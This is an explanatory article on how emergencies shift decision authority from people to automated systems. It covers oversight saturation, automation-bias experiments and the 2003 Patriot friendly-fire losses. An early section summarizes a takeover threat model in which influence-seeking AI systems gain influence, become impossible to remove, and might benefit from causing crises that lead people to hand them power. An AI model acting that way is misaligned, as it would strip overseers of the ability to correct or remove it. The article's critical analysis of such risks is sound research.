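# Emergencies, weakened human oversight and the delegation of authority to AI

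## How an emergency can move authority from people to machines

Emergency delegation means giving an automated system authority to decide or act that it would not have been given without the emergency. An air-defense crew under attack may let its battery fire without waiting for an order. A company whose moderators cannot reach the office may let software delete posts that no employee has read. The people in charge often have a good reason to do this, since a slow decision can do more harm than a wrong one.

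Delegating authority to AI in an emergency matters for AI safety because many proposals for controlling AI rely on human oversight, meaning an accountable person's practical ability to understand, refuse, stop or reverse what a system does in the time available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists available time among the organizational conditions for effective oversight. It also warns of arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An emergency can turn a workable arrangement into one like this within hours. The general claim is that emergencies move authority from people to machines, and that people do not always take it back.

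### Christiano's crisis

A well-known source of the idea is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Christiano notes that developers train AI by searching through many candidate behaviors and keeping whatever scores well. He argues that this does not reliably weed out influence-seeking systems, which tend to gain or keep influence whatever task they have. Such a system would also score well, because good performance leads people to use it more widely. Christiano does not claim to know how often these systems would arise. He expects them to look useful and harmless as long as people can recover from failures, but to become dangerous once society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at about the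 same time for related reasons.

He thinks the failure would probably come during a "period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. That would be the first moment when recovery was impossible, and it would create the local shocks that start the failure. In his scenario, a few automated systems go wrong in response to a shock and make the disturbance larger. Other systems then meet conditions unlike those of their training and fail too, while frightened people make mistakes. Afterwards nobody can correct course, because the influence-seeking systems are still in place and people probably cannot remove them.

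Christiano offers this as a sketch. He calls any precise vision of catastrophe highly unlikely, and in the discussion below the essay he said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. There is little evidence for the cascade. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, kept 226 sources after screening, only 23 of which concerned failures spreading from one system to another.

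The essay also differs from the general claim that crises move authority to machines. In Christiano's passage, society already depends on the machines when the shock arrives; he does not describe officials handing over more authority during the crisis. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes how that dependence could develop gradually. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but automation may take over that work too. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, suggested that people might voluntarily give AI systems more power during a crisis in order to deal with a catastrophe. He raised this as one reason such systems might gain from causing one, which is a further and more speculative claim. The general claim does not require misaligned AI and can be tested against history.

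### Four steps

The claim has four steps, and a case can support one step but contradict the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of any catastrophe argument should not be treated as evidence for the whole argument.

**An emergency leaves less time for each decision.** In an invented example from Thapa and colleagues, an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, and an attacker has tampered with one of the assistant's information sources. The assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, may accept the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Whether or not haste strengthens this bias, it makes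 the bias more dangerous by taking away the time a doubtful operator could have used to check elsewhere.

Having more cases than people can check weakens oversight even when reviewers are not rushed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills needed to judge the output. Saturation can begin long before any visible failure, so an organization may enter an emergency with its reviewers already overloaded.

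**Suspended rules.** Testing requirements, second signatures and waiting periods delay a system's introduction or its actions. In a crisis, an official may waive them. Unlike overload, a waiver is somebody's decision, and there is usually a written record of it. It may also be the right decision, because a system that must first pass a six-month trial will help few people in an epidemic that peaks in six weeks.

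**Authority that stays after the emergency.** Delegating authority to AI does not in itself mean losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Control then depends on whether these safeguards still work after the emergency. By then, the reviewers may have moved to other jobs, and a budget may assume the savings from delegation. This would be an example of the ratchet effect, in which powers expand in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back.

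### Delegation, deference and weaker testing

People use "handing control to the machine" to describe at least three different changes. One is formal delegation, which changes the rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, together with responsibility and accountability, within stated boundaries. It proposes stricter limits on tasks with irreversible effects, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than on drafting an email.

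Informal deference needs no new rule. The person officially still makes the decision but in practice follows the machine's advice. This can be hard to distinguish from formal delegation because, as *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes, organizational rules can give authority to a machine's outputs even though the machine holds no office. If a hospital asks its doctors to justify in writing every departure from a risk score, for example, they are still free to disagree with the score, but agreeing takes less effort.

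Review can also weaken before deployment, when an organization installs a system it has not properly tested. A person who carefully checks each output cannot make up for this. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the system's behavior over many cases and redesigns or retrains it. A program that does worse on one group of patients may produce no single report that looks wrong.

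The remedies therefore differ. A manager can revoke a formal delegation in an afternoon, but staff may keep deferring to the advice out of habit. Revoking the delegation also doesn't supply the missing test.

Two further terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", describe the person's role while the system runs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role. With a human in the loop, the output takes effect only if the person contributes something, such as an approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and the person can veto or change what it does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the "loop" wording to aviation, where the user must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorize consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human feedback also serves as training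 material.

Under Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, even if signing off has become routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that routine approval provides no oversight. Both can be true because "in the loop" describes how a process is structured, and an organization can keep that structure after people stop checking what they approve.

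### Six reviewers and 180 cases

An emergency can move authority from people to machines without anyone breaking a rule. In an invented example, six reviewers check a machine's proposed decisions. Each case takes 10 minutes, so together they clear 36 an hour. Then an emergency begins, and 180 cases arrive every hour. The managers can shorten each review to cover every case, keep reviews at 10 minutes and let the remaining cases wait, or let the machine decide the excess alone.

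| Choice | Cases a person checks per hour | Minutes per case | Cases decided by the machine alone per hour | Backlog after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything faster | 180 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the standard and queue | 36 | 10 | 0 | 1,152 |
| Delegate the excess | 36 | 10 | 144 | 0 |

Checking everything in 2 minutes best preserves the appearance of oversight. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) analyzes the same problem in software companies, where AI agents write code and a person approves each change. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions need approval with the rate at which people can meaningfully verify them. In the example, the first rate is five times the second. They argue that as this ratio grows, review breaks down at some threshold rather than declining smoothly. Past that threshold, a reviewer can no longer reconstruct what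 a decision does and how it might fail, and relies instead on substitutes such as a passed automated test. Adding more automated tests then makes the problem worse, because it gives the reviewer more of these substitutes but no more time. The records do not reveal the change, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the code carefully or glanced at it. The paper presents no data and does not estimate the threshold. Whether a factor of five exceeds it would depend on the work.

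Queuing lets reviewers examine each case properly, but the queue grows by 144 cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, the backlog would take the whole team 32 hours to clear, even if no new cases arrived. If the reviewers are in the loop, the machine's decision has no effect until someone reviews it, so a patient goes untreated or a payment stays frozen. If they are on the loop, the decision stands while the case waits. Four in five decisions then take effect before anyone has looked at them, and the managers have delegated authority to the machine without deciding to.

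One advantage of open delegation is that somebody has to choose which 144 of the 180 cases the machine will handle. If the machine is wrong in 9 of the 180 and managers pick the 36 cases for human review at random, those 36 will contain about two of the errors. Spending 2 minutes on each of the 180 would catch more, provided that a 2-minute review catches more than a fifth of the errors that a 10-minute review would. If Romanchuk and Bondar are right about the threshold, it may catch far fewer than that. Managers can do better than random selection by sending people the cases in which the machine is least confident, but only to the extent that its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Reviewers would still miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Testing before deployment would have measured how closely the machine's confidence matches its accuracy, but an emergency tends to cut testing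 short.

The organization has other options. If it could find 24 more trained reviewers, the resulting 30 could give every case its 10 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which considers fields where anyone may submit work, proposes limiting the material entering review so that it never exceeds capacity. This is possible for a scientific journal but mostly not for an emergency ward. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone answerable for whole batches or for the system, instead of requiring a signature on each decision. In the example, one person would then be answerable for the error rate of the 144 decisions and would need the power to halt them.

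### The rival hypothesis

Emergencies may also keep authority with people. Leaders in a crisis often pull decisions toward themselves, and people may start to scrutinize a system that nobody questioned in quiet times because the stakes have risen. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) gives this some support. It argued that a threat narrows attention, concentrates control among fewer, more senior people, and makes the organization fall back on its best-learned response. A threatened organization should then be very unlikely to turn to an untried machine. But the theory could also predict more reliance on machines. A few senior people with fewer sources of information are poorly placed to check a machine, and where the machine is already part of the routine, falling back on routine means relying on it. The 1981 paper based its argument on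 earlier studies and collected no new data. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) points to crew resource management, a training method, as one way to make organizations respond less rigidly to threats.

Automation can also save people time. Thapa and colleagues list uses for it in defending infrastructure, including sorting alerts and summarizing incidents, but add that operators need strict standards for timing, logging and human validation. If a machine assembled each case file and so cut a proper review from 10 minutes to 4, the six reviewers could clear 90 cases an hour instead of 36 while still making every decision themselves. However, reviewers who read only the machine's summary would lose some independence, because their view of the case would depend partly on the machine.

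Not every transfer of authority during an emergency happens because of the emergency. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move toward a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, would reduce the human's role step by step as confidence in the system grew. An organization with such a plan may carry it out earlier than intended, during a crisis. A transfer counts as emergency delegation only if the organization would otherwise have withheld the authority, and the best evidence of that is its rules and plans from before the crisis.

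## What time pressure and danger do to reliance on machine advice

If hurried or frightened people followed machine advice more readily than calm people do, informal deference to machines would grow in an emergency. Researchers have tested this on volunteers, often by measuring overreliance, or following machine advice that is wrong. The evidence for such an effect is weaker than the best-known experiment suggests. People often follow bad advice under pressure, but in two of the main studies they followed it about as often when nobody was timing them.

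### The staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, reported that all 26 participants in a mock fire followed a robot's directions, although half had just watched it navigate badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher led the volunteers to a conference room. On the way, some saw it enter the wrong room and circle twice. With the conference room door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

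The experiment cannot show that danger caused the obedience, because all 26 people faced the smoke, leaving no calm group for comparison. Only 13 had seen the robot perform badly. Even if one in five such people would refuse to follow it, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5% of the time. The robot's advice was also not plainly wrong, since the familiar way out lay along a smoky hallway. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a later experiment that gave people more reason to hesitate, because after a surprise smoke alarm the robot directed them to a more distant, unfamiliar exit.

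The 2016 team also ran small variants in which the robot's failure was more obvious. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteers it had broken down. In another, during the fire, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people in that variant did not leave the way they had come, though they did not necessarily all enter the dark room. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers in the whole project followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. Subtracting the main group leaves 16 people in the variants, 11 of whom followed. According to Georgia Tech, people did begin to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the fire itself. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure but had not tested this explanation.

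Staged fires let researchers observe what people do, which may differ from what they say they would do. Their value depends on whether participants believe the fire is real, and researchers can stage few of them. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls such experiments difficult and costly, and notes that many factors remain unexplored. Results with physical robots also vary. In a 2015 evacuation experiment by Boukas and colleagues, summarized in Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, the robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

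### Emergencies on a screen

In one set of online experiments, people were less willing to follow a robot's guidance when they were asked to imagine that their lives were in danger. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) describes the experiments, in which participants had to find their way out of a virtual maze and could ask a robot to guide them. One group could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly, while another read that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. People in the emergency version were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first round. After the robot had guided them badly once, the share choosing to follow it again fell by 50% in the emergency version and by 30% in the bonus version. Some participants in the bonus version said they did not trust the robot but kept using it because bad guidance seemed better than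 none.

Other people can influence whether someone follows a machine as much as the machine's record does. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, gave 480 online participants 40 seconds to leave a simulated office. 75% followed a robot that had made no mistakes, and 60% followed one that had earlier taken them on a roundabout route. When a crowd of simulated people ran the other way, the figures were 45% and 12%. The earlier mistake therefore reduced following much more when participants had an alternative to the robot. The volunteers in the staged fire had no crowd to follow, which may partly explain why they all obeyed.

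### Measuring how far advice moves people

Following a robot is a yes-or-no choice. Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial reliance with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an emergency planner guesses that 40 people need transport, a program estimates 60, and the planner settles on 55. The planner has moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. That is not necessarily a mistake, because the right answer might be 58. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. On average, people give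 outside advice a weight of only about 0.3.

The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalized measure that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still separating the final estimate from the advice. The two measures agree as long as the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, but not otherwise:

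| Planner's final estimate (first estimate 40, advice 60) | Weight of advice | Normalized measure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the planner has moved away from the advice, yet the normalized measure records some reliance on it.

### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a real program,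 whose detections were very accurate for about half the images and contained many errors for the rest.

Average reliance on the normalized measure rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small increase. Part of the increase may reflect inconsistency rather than deference to the AI. Two weeks separated the first estimate from the second, and any change between them counts toward the score unless the second estimate already matches the AI's. People who become less consistent when rushed would therefore tend to score higher even if they ignored the AI.

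The study also counted automation bias more strictly, using the minimum of 25% tumor content that one common sequencing method requires. A case counted if the participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the participant then switched to the AI's side. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, with 19 cases in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. But with so few cases and a wide spread within both groups, the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

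Average accuracy improved with the AI. Working alone, participants missed the true percentage by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points, so rushed experts who had it were slightly closer to the truth than unhurried experts who didn't. But a hospital that looked only at average error would miss that, at the 25% threshold, bad advice overturned 38 correct judgments, while correct advice fixed only 29 wrong ones.

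### Thirty seconds and a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a confident explanation. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

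In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had unlimited time. Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. In the table, the first two rows cover only puzzles on which the participant consulted the chatbot, and "frequent users" consulted it at least twice.

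| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers with no chatbot available | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers by frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct answers by frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The larger change was a 13-point fall in following *good* advice, perhaps because some participants ran out of time after opening the chat. Rushed people appeared to become worse at telling good advice from bad, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

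Correct answers from a chatbot more than offset the effect of the time limit. Frequent users who received correct answers scored 71.3% under time pressure, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with unlimited time. Frequent users had chosen to rely on the chatbot, however, so they may differ from the other participants in ways that affect their scores. An accurate chatbot raised performance both with and without the time limit, but it did not reduce the effect of time pressure. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on puzzles without the chatbot and on those where it was right.

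The third experiment offered participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The difference matters in emergencies, which raise the stakes but often delay feedback. An official allocating ventilators may not learn for weeks whether the machine's forecast was right.

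### Why the clock has opposite effects

Earlier studies of automation also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied on automation more when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the effect may depend on the task or its context.

Whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance on machine advice could depend partly on whether taking the advice saves time. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate was already on the screen, while checking it meant inspecting the cells, so a countdown left less time for checking without making the advice harder to get. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat and ask it a question, which used up some of their 30 seconds, and they consulted it on slightly fewer puzzles with the time limit than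 without it (49.9% against 53.9%). An operator who must open a second display to see a machine's recommendation may likewise skip it in a crisis and go by instinct, whereas a recommendation that flashes in the middle of the main display takes more effort to ignore than to accept.

How much time people have for a task probably matters too. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance software developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI and calculated the fraction that the tools had saved. If a job would take 20 steps unaided and 12 with AI, the score is 0.4. The average was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, a significant difference. The developers with one hour also tended to reuse the AI's output directly, with less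 back-and-forth.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the experiment to check whether their new score would detect the increase. A more conventional measure, the share of AI-written code that developers kept, did not differ significantly between the groups. They also found that developers who offloaded more work to the AI generally understood the finished program less well, although some used the tools to learn and understood it well. If that pattern holds in emergencies, people who build something in a hurry with AI may find it hard to correct afterwards.

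### Higher stakes

Danger makes mistakes more serious and leaves less time to decide. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) varied only the seriousness of mistakes. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first without AI and then with an AI system that was right on 28 of 40 images. For 24 people, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus depended on fairly easy accuracy targets. For 28 others, the disease was life-threatening and they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

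Johnson predicted that higher stakes would make people more careful. People in the high-stakes group did take longer over each diagnosis, but they were wrong significantly more often on the images that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy and trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. A stricter measure covered only cases where people were right at first and then saw the AI disagree. The median rate at which they kept their correct answer was 42% at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The two groups also rated the importance of the task almost equally, so the high-stakes story may not have worked as intended.

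The extra time seems to have done little good. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but only at low stakes. Johnson suggests that people who cannot verify their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure, perhaps because doing so spreads the responsibility. Alternatively, the hardest images may have caused both the long deliberation and the deference.

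### Workload and multitasking

Time pressure leaves less time for a judgment, while a heavy workload divides attention among several, and either can increase without the other. The developers given one hour handed more work to AI than those given four, but the two groups reported almost the same mental load (3.63 and 3.56, p = 0.88).

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown may not reproduce the pressure in a pathology laboratory, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting. They report that human factors research has mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, but that other studies have found it in people with only one task. The difficulty of verifying the machine's output may also contribute. That fits the puzzle experiments, where people worked on one problem at a time and, in some conditions, had unlimited time, yet still accepted most of the wrong answers they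 asked for.

Researchers distinguish commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A heavy workload may also cause omission errors, but these experiments could not detect them because the machine gave advice in every case. The guide robot always pointed somewhere, and the pathology program always gave a number. In a control room, the machine is silent most of the time, and a busy operator has good reason to attend to other things until it raises an alarm.

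### From volunteers to trained crews

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and none had trained with the machine as part of a crew. Expertise helps somewhat. In the pathology study, each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, for example) was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance, the same amount that the countdown added. But a pathologist who knows tissue well may still not know when the program fails. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that crews could learn this from drills that include wrong advice and reveal it immediately, provided the errors in the drills resemble the failures they later meet.

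The emotional state of people in real danger is also uncertain. Wagner describes evacuees as tense, confused and pliable, and argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results predict behavior in a real emergency. Yet Nayyar and Wagner cite research showing that panic is rare and that people tend to leave in calm, orderly groups. Crews also have colleagues who can contradict the machine, which might weaken its influence as the running crowd did. But their agreement adds little if they are all looking at the same faulty display. No ethics board would let a researcher reproduce the combination of fear, training and command that an air-defense crew faces under missile attack, as the Patriot crews did in Iraq in 2003.

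The size of the pressure effect is therefore a poor guide to what a crew will do, and even its direction may change with the design of the display. People also accept some wrong advice in calm conditions, at rates that vary widely with the task and the person, and this finding is more likely to carry over to real crews. An organization may thus transfer much of the practical authority to a machine adviser as soon as it installs one, before any emergency begins. These experiments give little reason to expect that danger will make operators better at catching the machine's mistakes.

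## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Over about a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews operated the batteries largely automatically, a practice carried over from an earlier war.

### How a battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where soldiers watch the radar picture. The radar follows each object as a "track". Software compares the track's flight path and other features with stored criteria and gives it a label, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals). The software also uses the reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically with a code.

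Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two modes in which a Patriot battery can operate. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop").

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army kept using the mode after the war, despite anecdotal reports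 of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect.

The 1984 guidance is good evidence that the Army would have withheld this authority without the emergency, and it did not restore the old rule when peace returned. But the emergency was not the only cause. Upgrades from 1988 onward had already given Patriot a limited role against ballistic missiles, and that role needed more automation regardless of when a war began. Hawley also blames the Army's pride in Patriot's apparent success.

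In 2003 the Army again expected missile attacks. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who accompanied a Patriot battalion, describes briefings that predicted chemical or biological warheads. If dozens of missiles arrive together, a crew that must approve each shot will fall behind, and one missed warhead could kill a great many people. Hawley himself accepts that such an attack calls for near-autonomous operation. But no mass attack came. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine missile engagements in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

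That ratio matters even if the software is very accurate. Suppose it mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would make about four such errors. With nine real missiles, those four errors would be almost a third of the tracks labeled as missiles. With 900 real missiles, they would be less than half a percent, and a crew would do well to trust the label.

### The Tornado

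At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The battery's software had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile heading straight for it. The criteria for that label covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

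The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it did not have the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The software had labelled the aircraft a hostile missile partly because it gave no IFF reply, so the lack of a reply to the crew's query was weaker confirmation of that label than it seemed.

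Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and American witness statements, put it at about one minute. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported less than a minute and said the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure has the best support, but even a minute left little time to ask anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery.

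The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they fired before that could happen.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the labeling criteria and the route that planners had given returning aircraft. The British list is more useful because IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and the other safeguards are meant to cover those failures.

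### The F-16 and the standby order

On 25 March, an American F-16 destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. Bertuccelli (2004), in a presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists no injuries. The Defense Science Board attributed the attack to a belief that the battery was an enemy missile system.

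After the Tornado loss, some Patriot units had put their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby cannot fire, so commanders could leave the system in automatic mode and still get what Hawley calls a "second look" before any engagement. But standby was the only thing preventing a launch, so returning a launcher to "ready" while the screen showed a hostile missile was, in effect, an order to fire.

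### The F/A-18

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for a missile and notified the battalion's command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made all three groups more confident in their mistake.

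According to Hawley, the officer directing the engagement then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired by itself. The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Hawley's account nobody knowingly decided to shoot, but according to Central Command, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles.

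The accounts also disagree about what was on the screens. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says radar interference created a false missile track, and that the Patriot missile, searching for its target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the dispute may never be settled.

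Riggs also describes a second battery, about 100 miles to the south, whose screen showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire while they checked whether the flight data matched the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot down White's jet showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command center. It had authority to fire but did not, because its officers no longer trusted the system. Riggs relies on unnamed Army sources. If they are right, the crews could hold fire despite what the system showed once they had a reason to doubt it and a little time.

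Some people in the Army had that reason before the war. Riggs quotes an internal Army report that found a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a battalion's operations center, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

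### "A substantial success"

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight interceptions as successful and the ninth as probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But Hawley counted two friendly aircraft among the 11 targets that US batteries had engaged, or 18%.

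Both figures are correct. The board's measures how well Patriot stopped missiles, while Hawley's measures how reliable decisions to fire were. Eleven is a small sample, and a third possible measure, two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights, makes the system look very safe. But those two losses led commanders to stop Patriot crews from firing on their own authority.

The board criticized the IFF equipment, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and the poor sharing of radar data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It also found that the largely automatic protocol was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control.

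Hawley puts more weight on the crews' preparation. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defense artillery, had asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", a phrase Hawley repeats in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley's team found that prewar tests had shown problems with Patriot's labels, but that little of this had reached the crews' training. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized that training for relying on rote drills. More recently, a Patriot platoon leader quoted by CAPSS (2026), an Indian defense think tank, made a similar complaint, calling the practice battles unrealistic and saying they teach soldiers to "just react".

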